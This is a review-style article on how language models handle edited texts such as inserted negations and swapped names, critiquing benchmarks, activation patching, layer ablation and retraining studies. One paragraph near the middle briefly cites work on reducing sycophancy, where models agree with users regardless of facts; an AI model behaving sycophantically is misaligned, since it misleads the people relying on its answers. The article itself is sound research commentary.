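A weaker bias is an improvement for anyone using the model, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better at following edits. For Llama-3.1-8B, there is little such evidence. Before retraining, the model answered 73 of the 98 original dialogues correctly, but failed on an edited version of 25 of those 73. After retraining, it answered 86 correctly and failed on an edited version of 28 of them, so the failure rate stayed at about a third. On the 139 answer-changing edits, its correct answers rose from 104 to 107. Those edits seem to lead to "no" more often than to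 "yes", so a model that says "no" less often has less to gain on them. Llama-3.2-3B did become less fragile by this measure, going from failures after an edit in 33 of 53 groups to 28 of 76.

The separate test of whether models can recall who and what is where gives better evidence of real learning. It has 364 yes/no questions about 15 dialogues cut off at successive points, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of them. After retraining, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, with 58 more correct answers on "yes" questions and only five fewer on "no" questions. Its d′ rose from 1.23 to 1.87, so a shift in bias toward answering "yes" can't explain all of the improvement.

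Two gaps in the design make it hard to tell what caused all these gains. First, the prompt seems to have changed along with the model. The paper lists a prompt for the ordinary tests that asks for yes or no and then an explanation, but its prompt for retraining and the tests that followed asks only for the label. Second, the study had no comparison model retrained only on unedited dialogues, so practice at answering yes/no questions about fruit and rooms may have helped as much as the edits did.

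### Copying values from the edited dialogue into the original

To see where in the model an edit takes effect, Vashistha and colleagues used activation patching on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that a model holds for each position in the text and that every layer adds to. They copied the residual stream at one layer from the run on the edited dialogue into the run on the original, and let the later layers finish as usual. They did this for each layer in turn and measured

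direct effect at layer ℓ = P(a | original, with layer ℓ copied from the edited run) − P(a | original)

Here *a* is the correct answer to the edited version. Suppose the original says that Lucas put the apples in the kitchen, the edit inserts "didn't", and the model gives "no" a probability of 5% on the original. If copying layer 17 raises this probability to 80%, the direct effect there is 0.75. They used only pairs in which the model answered the edited version correctly and gave the opposite answer to the original, since otherwise there would be no change of answer to trace.

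In one dialogue that Phi-3.5-mini got right both before and after retraining, copying values into the retrained model had little effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17. Retraining also widened the gap between the probabilities the model gave *a* on the two versions, lowering the probability on the original dialogue and raising it on the edited one.

The residual stream at layer 17 also contains the output of every earlier layer, so the patch doesn't isolate the contribution of a single layer, as Vashistha and colleagues write that it does. They appear to have copied values only at positions where the two texts line up, leaving the edited word as it was in the original. If so, a jump at layer 17 would mean that attention has by then carried enough information about the edited word to the rest of the text to decide the answer, though the decisive step may have happened in an earlier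 layer.

The larger problem is that they show only three examples, and the results differ among them. In the second, the jump for the retrained Phi-3.5-mini comes between layers 14 and 15, and in the third its confidence climbs after layer 5. On the second example, Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse pattern, with an early rise at layer 5 and a steep drop between layers 15 and 16. These examples don't show where Phi-3.5-mini usually processes an edit, or where language models in general do.

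### Switching off one feed-forward block at a time

In the other internal experiment, Vashistha and colleagues set the output of one layer's feed-forward block (MLP) to zero at every position, asked every question in the dataset again, and compared the accuracy, A_ℓ, with that of the intact model, A₀. They called the layer useful if A_ℓ was lower than A₀ and harmful if it was higher.

In Phi-3.5-mini, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, the researchers found layers 2, 9 and 16 useful and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 harmful. The harmful layers had the most effect on dialogues in which "and" and "or" were swapped, and the least on those in which names or things were swapped. After retraining, they had less effect on both kinds of dialogue. The researchers conclude that the harmful layers contain misleading signals or shortcuts.

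The rule sets no minimum rise in accuracy, so a single extra correct answer is enough to label a layer harmful, and chance alone can decide the label. If switching off a block changed 20 answers, each as likely to become right as wrong, the net change would typically be four or five answers in either direction, and the layer would be labelled on that basis. The ranking of edits has the same weakness if the manual split contains as few "and"/"or" edits as it seems to, because chance affects accuracy more in small groups.

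Answer bias could also make some layers look harmful. Phi-3.5-mini answers "no" too often on the manual split and "yes" too often on the synthetic one. On either split, switching off a block that pushes the model towards its overused answer would tend to raise accuracy, even if the block plays no part in following the dialogue. Separate "yes" and "no" accuracies for each layer would have shown whether this happened, but the paper gives only the total.

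A similar experiment in *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a clearer result. It used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the "not". Zhou and colleagues stopped the attention heads in the later layers from bringing in information from elsewhere in the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B, and it also rose in the four other models. They chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they measured the gain, which slightly inflates it. But accuracy on the prompts without "not" stayed near its usual level, so fixing errors on negated prompts did not cause many new errors on the others.

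### Two penalties aimed at particular layers

Vashistha and colleagues then tried to strengthen the useful layers and weaken the harmful ones during retraining. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and they added two terms to the usual one:

loss = L_CE + α · L_amplify + β · L_suppress

L_CE is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. For L_amplify, they attached a small classifier to the MLP output of each useful layer and had it predict yes or no from that output alone. The term is the classifiers' average error, so reducing it pushes those layers to carry the answer. L_suppress is the average squared size of the MLP outputs in the harmful layers:

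L_suppress = average over harmful layers ℓ and examples i of ‖h_ℓ(i)‖²

where h_ℓ(i) is the list of numbers that layer ℓ's MLP puts out for example i. They tried each penalty on Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, with a weight of 0.001. For Phi-3.5-mini they suppressed layers 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31, leaving out 5 and 6 without saying why.

To judge the result, they again switched off the MLP blocks one at a time. Removing any layer now lowered accuracy, so none counted as harmful. But training adjusts all the layers to work together, so removing one afterwards usually does damage. Ordinary retraining might have had the same effect, and they had already found that it made results on two kinds of edit less sensitive to the harmful layers. They report no robust accuracy for models trained with either penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalties help with edited dialogues.

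### What a stronger test would need

A stronger test would use some dialogues to choose the harmful layers and others to measure the effect of the penalty. It would compare four versions of a model: one with ordinary retraining, one with the penalty on the chosen layers, one with the same penalty on randomly picked layers, and one retrained only on unedited dialogues. Each version would need several training runs, the same prompt throughout, and separate accuracies for "yes" and "no". For patching, the test would average the direct effect over all suitable pairs.

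A control that needs even less computation is to leave the model as it is and change the cut-off, counting its answer as "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds, say, 20% instead of 50%. If that alone brought Llama-3.2-3B close to its retrained score, the model would have learned little about dialogues from retraining. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* already uses some of the other safeguards. It compares the components it selects with matched random ones and tests its retrained model on question sets from outside the training data.

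### Other training with edited texts

Some better-controlled evidence suggests that edited texts are useful for training. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger one on questions about a passage. They had GPT-4o-mini change each passage as little as possible so that it supported a different answer, such as another person or date. They kept the rewritten passage only if the larger model gave the new answer and relied on the passage for it. With 32 pairs of original and rewritten passages, the small T5 models gave the exact correct answer to trivia questions from TriviaQA 8.77 percentage points more often than with original passages alone on the same training budget. The models write out a name or a number, so a preference for "no" can't explain the gain. But these scores come from ordinary question sets, so they don't directly show whether the models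 follow edits better.

Adding edited examples to the training data can also lower accuracy. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), it consistently did so on hand-edited English test items for XNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It generally helped when the task was sorting texts by topic.

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead, which is how a listener gets from "some" to "not all". Unlike PragWorld, it included a control model that had the same training without the comparison. On PragMega, a test of implied meaning, Qwen3-14B scored 81.7% before training, 84.6% with the control training and 85.8% with the comparison. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on such questions, and the last 1.2 points are well within the margin of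 error. *PragReST* also tested an existing method that trains only certain layers. This lowered the PragMega score to 77.5%, but the method used different training data, so the choice of layers may not be the cause.

Other researchers train only on edits that preserve the answer. Irpan, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about what the user believes. Matching the model's outputs and matching its internal values reduced sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) equally well. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the idea to MLP blocks, penalizing differences in their values between the two prompts. This is more selective than L_suppress, which shrinks a layer's output for every text. But if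 an edit changes the answer by adding the word "not", the same penalty would train the model to ignore that word. Even with irrelevant cues, consistency training can make sycophancy worse, as it did in experiments cited by *Position* (2026).

The effect of such training on other kinds of text is hard to predict. Laubrock added 2,000 news texts to a model's training data, each correctly labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements on chat messages were reversed.

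## Deleting or reversing the sentence that an answer depends on

Training on edited texts can have a narrow effect. In an earlier study, *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) trained models to notice when the sentence supporting an answer had been deleted from a story. The models learned to do this but got no better at noticing when the sentence had been changed to support the opposite answer. The first version of the paper dates from 2022, so the models are old, but few studies have compared the two failures so directly.

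### A definition of faithfulness to a text

Chaturvedi and colleagues mainly used CoQA, a collection of stories that each come with a sequence of questions. In one story, a white kitten named Cotton lives in a barn. The questions ask what colour she was, where she lived, and then whether she lived alone. For each answer, annotators marked the passage that supports it, which the researchers call the rationale. The rationale for the last answer is "But Cotton wasn't alone in her little home above the barn, oh no."

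They call a model semantically faithful if it gives an answer exactly when the text supports that answer. In their notation, for a text T, a question Q and an answer ψ:

T, Q ⊫ ψ if and only if M_T, Q ⊫ ψ

The left side means the text supports ψ as an answer to Q, and the right side means the model gives ψ after reading the text. The full definition also requires the model to give the same answer to two questions that are equivalent given the text.

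They tested this with two kinds of edit. If d(T) is the story without the rationale and n(T) is the story with the rationale reversed, then

- deletion: T, Q ⊫ ψ, but d(T), Q ⊯ ψ
- reversal: T, Q ⊫ ψ, but n(T), Q ⊫ ¬ψ

where ⊯ means "does not support" and ¬ψ is the opposite answer. A faithful model should answer "unknown" after a deletion, and switch from yes to no or from no to yes after a reversal. PragWorld has no counterpart to the deletion test, because it accepts only yes or no.

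### Deleting the rationale

Removing only the rationale would not always remove the information, because a later sentence may repeat it. In one CoQA story, a girl says that her father has lost his job, and a friend mentions it again later. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore cut each story off right after the rationale, then deleted every sentence that contained part of the rationale.

The models caused a second problem. After training on CoQA, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which date from 2018 and 2019, can only choose an answer such as yes, no or unknown, or copy a stretch of the story (a span). If the deletion removed the only mention of the answer, a model could not repeat its old answer even if it ignored the edit, so it would pass the test automatically. To prevent this, the researchers put the answer back at the end as loose words. In their example, the story reads "Alan works in an office.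 He goes to a nearby park after work", and the question is where Alan goes after work. The edited story reads "Alan works in an office. park." They did this for 5,351 of the 7,271 test questions.

In another version, they replaced the loose answer words with a whole sentence that GPT-3.5 wrote to contain them. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model produced exactly the original answer.

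| Model | Rationale present | Rationale deleted, loose words added | Rationale deleted, generated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 |

With loose words, the models still gave the old answer about half the time. XLNet, for example, answered that Cotton did not live alone. Two versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had no special training on CoQA. The version text-davinci-002 gave the old answer to 46.4% of the questions, and text-davinci-003 to 28.0%.

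Some of these failures look like word matching, where the model picks a phrase of the right type regardless of what it describes. In one story, a boy and a puppy had been friends for almost a year. The researchers deleted that sentence and added one, written by GPT-3.5, about a person who hadn't seen their family in almost a year because of the pandemic. When asked how long the boy and the puppy had been friends, XLNet-large still answered "almost a year".

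But the test also counts some reasonable answers as failures. When asked who created the film *Do the Right Thing*, XLNet-base still answered Spike Lee after the deletion. That answer is correct, and the model could have learned it in training.

The models also had few training examples of answering "unknown", which was the correct answer to only 1.26% of CoQA's training questions. A model trained almost entirely on answerable questions will guess, and a loose "park" at the end of a story is a good candidate. On HotpotQA, a second collection of questions, based on Wikipedia, "unknown" was never the answer in training, and the models gave the original answer in 48.5% to 70.0% of cases. RoBERTa-large matched the original answer more often after the deletion (70.0%) than before it (64.5%), presumably because the loose words marked exactly where the answer began and ended.

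If a model gives the same answer after the deletion, the experiment shows only that the model didn't need the deleted sentence to reach that answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues say this in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they argue that the deleted information played no causal part in the answer. That claim is too strong, because XLNet may have used the sentence about Cotton's company when it was there and guessed "no" when it wasn't.

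### Training models to answer "unknown"

To fix the problem, they trained the models on three versions of each story at once: the full story and the shortened story, each with the normal answer, and the story without its rationale, with "unknown" as the answer. They call this intervention-based training. Afterwards, the models gave the old answer to 5.0% to 6.4% of the questions with a deleted rationale, down from about half.

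Scores on the full stories fell slightly, from 77.7% to 76.9% for RoBERTa-large and from 78.9% to 75.8% for XLNet-large. XLNet-large also answered "unknown" somewhat too often, doing so for 5.1% of the questions about full stories when fewer than 1% of them had no answer.

The models may have succeeded partly through a shortcut. During training, the answer was always "unknown" when a story ended in loose words, so a model could learn to respond to the loose words rather than to the missing rationale. The generated sentences remove that cue because they are proper sentences, so a model that had learned only the shortcut should stop answering "unknown" when they are added.

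| Model after the new training | "Unknown" with loose words | "Unknown" with a generated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.1% | 45.5% |
| BERT-large | 94.3% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| XLNet-base | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| XLNet-large | 95.4% | 73.9% |

RoBERTa passed this check, but BERT seems to have relied heavily on the loose words. The table understates BERT's drop because it includes 1,920 questions that needed no added words and so were the same in both tests. On the stories with a generated sentence, BERT-base answered "unknown" at most a third of the time. RoBERTa may still have used another shortcut, since many of the generated sentences are unrelated to the story and a model could learn to detect the mismatch.

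### Reversing the rationale

For the reversal test, the researchers took 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and rewrote the rationales so that the correct answer switched. They rarely just inserted "not", because this can make a story read oddly, and a model might react to the oddness rather than the meaning. In one news story, an official said that someone had apparently kicked a door in, and the question asked whether the house was broken into. In the rewritten story, the door was open, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in".

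Only 72 of the 275 rewrites added or removed "no" or "not", and about 25 of those made no other change. The edits are therefore much less controlled than PragWorld's, and a failure may come from the new wording as well as from the reversal.

The last column below is not in the paper but follows from its figures.

| Model | Right on the original | Right on the rewrite | Right on both | Right on the rewrite when right on the original |
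|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2% | 58.9% | 41.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 84.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% | 61% |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8% | 61.8% | 47.6% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2% | 72.7% | 67.3% | 71% |
| XLNet-base | 85.1% | 64.7% | 52.0% | 61% |
| XLNet-large | 90.2% | 68.7% | 59.6% | 66% |
| text-davinci-002 | 88.0% | 61.1% | 53.5% | 61% |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.2% | 61.5% | 56.7% | 60% |

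The six smaller models lost about 20 points. The paper also reports a drop of about 20 for InstructGPT, but its table shows drops of 27 and 33. RoBERTa-large was still right on 73% of the rewritten stories. It would have been right on about 6% if it had repeated all its original answers, so a drop doesn't mean that a model ignored the rewrites. When RoBERTa-large got the original right, it also got the rewrite right about 70% of the time.

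On HotpotQA, some models nearly ignored the edits. The researchers rewrote the texts for 159 questions, most of which ask whether two things share a property. For example, where a question asked whether two publications were both magazines, they changed one of them to a book. BERT-base was right on 68.6% of the originals and 39.0% of the rewrites, but on both versions in only 8.8% of pairs. It was therefore right on exactly one version in 90% of pairs. Since the two correct answers are opposites, it must have given the same answer to both versions in those pairs, assuming that it always answered yes or no. The model was hardly using the text, so its 68.6% on the originals overstates its reading ability.

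On CoQA, RoBERTa-large failed to switch its answer on 6 of about 25 simple insertions of "not" (roughly 24%) and on 67 of about 250 harder rewrites (27%). With so few simple insertions, the two rates are indistinguishable. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the models could generally handle the simple insertions and that the harder rewrites caused the problems, because only 6 of RoBERTa-large's 73 failures involved a simple insertion. But that count reflects how few simple insertions there were, and isn't evidence that simple negation was easier.

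The evidence of that is better for InstructGPT. The researchers wrote one-sentence descriptions of coloured objects to test whether models know which object has which property. When they added "not" to the descriptions, as in "a house that was not red", both versions of InstructGPT answered every question correctly.

Some of the reversals also have a questionable answer key. In one story, the correct answer to whether anyone broke in is supposed to be "no", but an open door only leaves it *possible* that the killers were invited in. In another, two fish need a bottle to send a note to a girl, and in the rewrite they never find one. Asked whether the fish wrote back, RoBERTa-base answered "yes". The answer in the key is "no", but the fish could have written a note that they couldn't send. The researchers report no human score on the rewritten stories, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point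 drop such cases explain.

### Why the training did not carry over

Intervention-based training did not significantly change results on the reversal test, probably because the model never saw two versions of a story that gave the same question opposite answers. During training, it had to distinguish stories that contained the rationale from stories that didn't. It could do well by checking whether a story contained anything relevant to the question, without getting better at working out which answer the story supported. A reversed rationale is still relevant to the question, so this check would not detect the reversal.

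Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. BERT-like models summarize the whole input as a list of numbers, which helps them choose an answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared these summaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In RoBERTa-large, deleting the rationale left the summary much the same under ordinary training (a similarity of 0.88) but changed it a lot after the new training (0.47). Deleting the part of the story after the rationale had almost no effect in either case. The new training had made the model sensitive to whether the rationale was present. They did not make the same comparison for reversed rationales, which would have tested the explanation directly.

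The obvious remedy is to train on reversed stories too. The researchers didn't try it, because each reversal had to be written by hand and training would have needed far more than 275 reversals.

### CondaQA separates three ways of editing a negation

Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, got around that shortage by paying crowdworkers to write the edits. Their collection has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. The passages express negation in over 200 ways, from "not" and "without" to "illegal" and "in the absence of". The workers edited each passage in three ways:

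- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but words the negation differently, as when "an uncommon form" of a disease becomes "a rare form".
- A scope edit keeps the negation but changes what it applies to.
- An affirmative edit removes the negation, so that the passage describes the opposite.

One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In the scope edit, only the car survives, so the answer changes from yes to no. The question stays the same in every version, whereas *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* negates the question.

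This design addresses two weaknesses of the reversal test. First, scope edits changed the answers to 70.6% of the questions and affirmative edits changed 77.7%, so the questions whose answers stayed the same can serve as a control. Second, five people answered each test question, and the researchers mostly kept only questions on which at least four agreed. This removes many disputed answers, but it also raises the human score.

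CondaQA's main measure, group consistency, is the same as robust accuracy, with four versions of the passage in each group. The best model in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2-3B, which had been trained on 20 other question collections and then on CondaQA. It answered 73.26% of the questions correctly, but it was correct on all four versions in only 42.18% of the groups. People answered 91.94% of the questions correctly and were correct on all four versions in 81.58% of the groups. Always giving the most common answer would score 47.75% on the questions and 1.35% on the groups.

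When UnifiedQA-v2-3B had answered correctly for the original passage, it also answered correctly for 91.03% of the scope edits that left the answer the same, but for only 63.23% of those that changed it. The 28-point gap suggests that the model too often kept its old answer, rather than simply being confused by any new wording.

### Scores since 2022

Large models have improved on CondaQA, but as of early 2025 they still scored far below people. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B without training either on CondaQA. The table gives the percentage of groups in which every listed version was answered correctly.

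| Versions | UnifiedQA-v2-3B (2022) | o3-mini (2025) | Llama-3.3-70B (2025) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 72.8 | 69.6 | 76.5 | 93.7 |
| Original and scope edit | 55.7 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| Original and affirmative edit | 57.2 | 56.9 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
| All four | 42.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 81.6 |

The newer models' scores come from a smaller set of questions than the 2022 score, so differences of a few points mean little. Text-davinci-002 is a fairer comparison because it also had no training on CondaQA. It passed only 16.3% of the groups in 2022.

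Part of the remaining gap may come from flaws in CondaQA. Researchers in the field judged only 61% of the scope edits and 58% of the questions to be valid in a small sample that Gill and colleagues showed them. An item counted as valid if it followed the instructions given to the crowdworkers, but a question can break those instructions and still have a clear answer. Because people passed more than 80% of the groups, flawed items are unlikely to explain most of the 33-point gap.

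Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write a version of CondaQA, and found that some models did better on it. GPT-4o passed 37.2% of the human-written groups and 47.7% of the generated ones. Llama-3.3-70B did worse on the generated groups, dropping from 51.2% to 36.4%. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 groups, so GPT-4o's gain amounts to five groups. Still, the gain is a reason for caution about PragWorld's synthetic split, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote.

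More recent work on CondaQA has concentrated on small models. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, gave RoBERTa-large extra training on two tasks: predicting whether the next sentence in a text contains a negation, and telling a real next sentence from one with its negation added or removed. The model's group score rose from 29.6% to 34.8%. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, used only the first task but covered far more negative words. They report a rise from 12.7% to 33.4%, with words such as "uncomfortable" helping most. Their gain is four times as large almost entirely because their starting score was lower, even though both papers used the same model and trained it on CondaQA in the ordinary way. For Llama-3.2-3B, which Tan and Blanco did not train on CondaQA, the extra training raised the score only from 14.8% to 15.3%.

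Newer large models do much better on short logic questions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewords 350 questions in ways that have a known effect on the answer, such as adding a double negation. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across all versions for 86.6% of the questions, and the reasoning model o4-mini did so for 96.9%. On double negations alone, they scored 93.1% and 98.0%. These high scores don't show that the same models would close the gap on CondaQA, because these questions test logical form, while CondaQA tests understanding of what a negated statement implies about an everyday situation.

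Negation also remains difficult when a model has to track many facts at once. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (2026) tested 14 models on entity tracking at increasing levels of difficulty. Negation reduced their accuracy by 23% to 32%, and at the hardest level even the strongest models were right less than 35% of the time.

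## Swapped names, swapped properties and changed numbers

When an edit inserts "not", a model may react to the new word without working out what it applies to. A swap adds no such cue, because the edited text has exactly the same words as the original.

### Why a swap is a strict test

In the text "Nora put the lamp in the study. Omar put the clock in the attic," swapping the two names, the two objects or the two rooms produces a different text with the same words.

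| Text | Did Nora move the lamp? | Is the lamp in the study? | Did Nora put anything in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names swapped | No | Yes | No |
| Objects swapped | No | No | Yes |
| Rooms swapped | Yes | No | No |

A program that uses only which words occur in a text must give the same answer to a question for all four texts, so it is right exactly half the time. Each swap changes the answers to two of the questions but not the third, which therefore serves as a control.

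A program could still get the whole table right by checking whether two words, such as "lamp" and "study", are in the same sentence. That rule fails when "Nora gave Omar the lamp" becomes "Omar gave Nora the lamp", because only the order of the names shows who ends up with the lamp. Even order isn't enough if the test includes "Nora got the lamp from Omar", where the person named first ends up with it.

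### The blue car in front of a red house

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested whether models match each property to the right object. They wrote 130 one-sentence stories from five templates, such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." For each story they asked two questions with the answer "yes" ("Was the car blue?" and "Was the house red?") and two with the answer "no" ("Was the car red?" and "Was the house blue?"). They then asked all 520 questions again in another form, such as "Was there a red car?" instead of "Was the car red?" The models are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

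| Model | "Was the car red?" Right | Answered "no" | "Was there a red car?" Right | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.0% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| BERT-large | 95.2% | 51.0% | 77.3% | 27.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| XLNet-base | 50.6% | 6.0% | 50.8% | 0.7% |
| XLNet-large | 75.2% | 74.8% | 79.8% | 36.3% |

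XLNet-large was about equally accurate on both forms, but it mostly answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Replacing "there" with "the", which gives the ungrammatical "Was the a red car?", made the models behave much as they had with the first form. The word "there" therefore caused the change, not the order of "red" and "car".

BERT-base's figures for the second form imply that it got 60% of the "yes" questions and 79% of the "no" questions right, so it had some information about which colour went with which object. This was not apparent when it answered "no" to every question. It may only have been matching phrases, because the colour comes directly before its object in every template, and a model can answer "Was there a red car?" by checking whether the story contains "red car".

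The two InstructGPT models did much better. Text-davinci-002 answered 96.7% of the 1,040 questions correctly. When it was wrong, adding a space to the prompt often reversed its answer. Text-davinci-003 made no errors, but in 14 of 26 cases it answered a question like "Was there a red car?" with "not necessarily" instead of "no". Chaturvedi and colleagues treat this as instability. "Not necessarily" is arguably the more careful answer, because a story about a blue car doesn't rule out a red one nearby. But a consistent model would have given that answer all 26 times.

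### Two people and two verbs in one sentence

A newer test can't be solved with the same-sentence shortcut. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Without first reasoning in writing, the model had to say what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes. Each sentence contains both names and both verbs, so the model has to work out which name goes with which verb.

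On 400 such prompts, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 regularly gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A model could score 75% by connecting one person to each object and guessing about the other person, so even that score would not be a success.

When the researchers stated the same facts in four short sentences ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were nearly perfect, so the combined sentence caused the trouble. Bogdan and Lindsey think combining the facts forces a model to attach two relationships to the single word "food". Models also did much better when the names came after the object, which supports this explanation.

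Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a related weakness in the internal representations of four models. People judge two sentences to be less alike when the roles differ, but the models' overall representations reflected grammar rather than who did what to whom. Some attention heads did capture the roles, but this information had little influence on the overall representations.

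When facts are in separate sentences, models seem to rely on the order in which they are mentioned. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou measured how a model's internal values changed when the question switched from one person to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to a question about a list with new names and foods should make the model answer from the fact in the corresponding place. This worked in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

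The added values therefore carried something like "the second fact", and the model took the food from the new list. A model that works this way can handle a swap of two foods, because it reads whichever food is now in that position. But Zhou also found that the first fact is the easiest to reach and that the signals for later facts lie close together, so a swap test should ask about people at different positions in the list.

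### Lost facts and badly used facts

A model may fail a swap because it lost track of the facts or because it remembered them but used them badly. Vashistha and colleagues provide some evidence about which is happening. Their memory test asks 364 yes/no questions about shortened versions of unedited PragWorld dialogues. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on the unedited dialogues in the main, hand-edited part of the benchmark.

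| Model | Memory test, "yes" | Memory test, "no" | Memory test, all | Main test, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 92.9% | 86.0% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9% | 88.5% | 85.2% | 74.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6% | 84.6% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7% | 94.0% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 3.3% | 51.6% | 49.0% |

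The two smallest models scored near chance because one answered "no" to almost every question and the other answered "yes", so their scores are weak evidence of what they remembered.

GPT-3.5 got 14% of the memory questions wrong and 29% of the main questions about unedited dialogues. If it lost facts equally often in both tests, lost facts would explain at most about half of its errors in the main test. The rest would come from how it used the facts, such as when judging whether a speaker is "sure". For Phi-3.5-mini, the two error rates are close (18% and 21%), so lost facts could explain most of its errors. The comparison is rough because the shortened dialogues are easier to remember. The memory test also contains no edits, so it can't show whether a model replaces an old fact with a new one.

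Larger models rarely lose track of facts in short texts. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had near 100% accuracy at every level of difficulty. People were right 75.3% of the time when naming the object's final place and 79.3% when choosing between two options, but they had only 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer. Replacing the objects with made-up words or improbable things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so stored knowledge about where objects usually belong can't explain their success.

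Llama-3.3-70B still gave wrong answers on 17% of PragWorld's unedited dialogues. Those dialogues are longer and less direct, but the contrast suggests that losing track of objects was not the model's main problem with them.

Models have more difficulty when a fact changes partway through a conversation. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which a customer asks for something, such as a restaurant booking, and later changes a detail. They trained simple classifiers to identify the details from the models' internal values. After a change, the classifiers could identify the old detail at the point where the customer gave it (87% to 90% accuracy) and the new detail at the point where it replaced the old one (89% to 94%), with chance at 50%. These models can't revise what they computed for earlier words, so both details remain available and the answer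 depends on which one the model uses.

To test that choice, Dokme and Heck made pairs of dialogues that mentioned the same two details and differed only in a final cue showing which one applied. A model passed a pair if it chose the correct detail in both dialogues. Qwen-7B passed 2.7% of the pairs and Llama-70B passed 72.1%. Random guessing would pass 25%, so Qwen-7B must usually have chosen the same detail both times. Both details were in the text, so this looks like a failure to use the facts.

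Qwen-7B's mistakes in ordinary use were more mixed. It left 687 required details out of its database searches. In 197 cases, its internal values indicated that the detail was needed and its probabilities did not favour a wrong value. In 230 cases, its internal values didn't seem to indicate that the detail was needed. Its probabilities favoured a wrong value in 38 cases, and the other 222 were unclear.

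Models rely, at least sometimes, on the sentence that makes the change. In *TPBench*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) deleted the customer's turn that changed a detail, then asked models for the detail's current value. Accuracy fell sharply, but deleting an irrelevant turn of similar length and position by the same speaker made no difference.

Correct answers can also come from a faulty shortcut. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. They could read the contents of the box in question from CodeLlama-13B's internal values at the end of the text with nearly 90% accuracy, but could read the locations of objects across all the boxes with less than 30% accuracy. The model seems to gather the relevant facts when it reaches the question instead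 of keeping a running record of every box.

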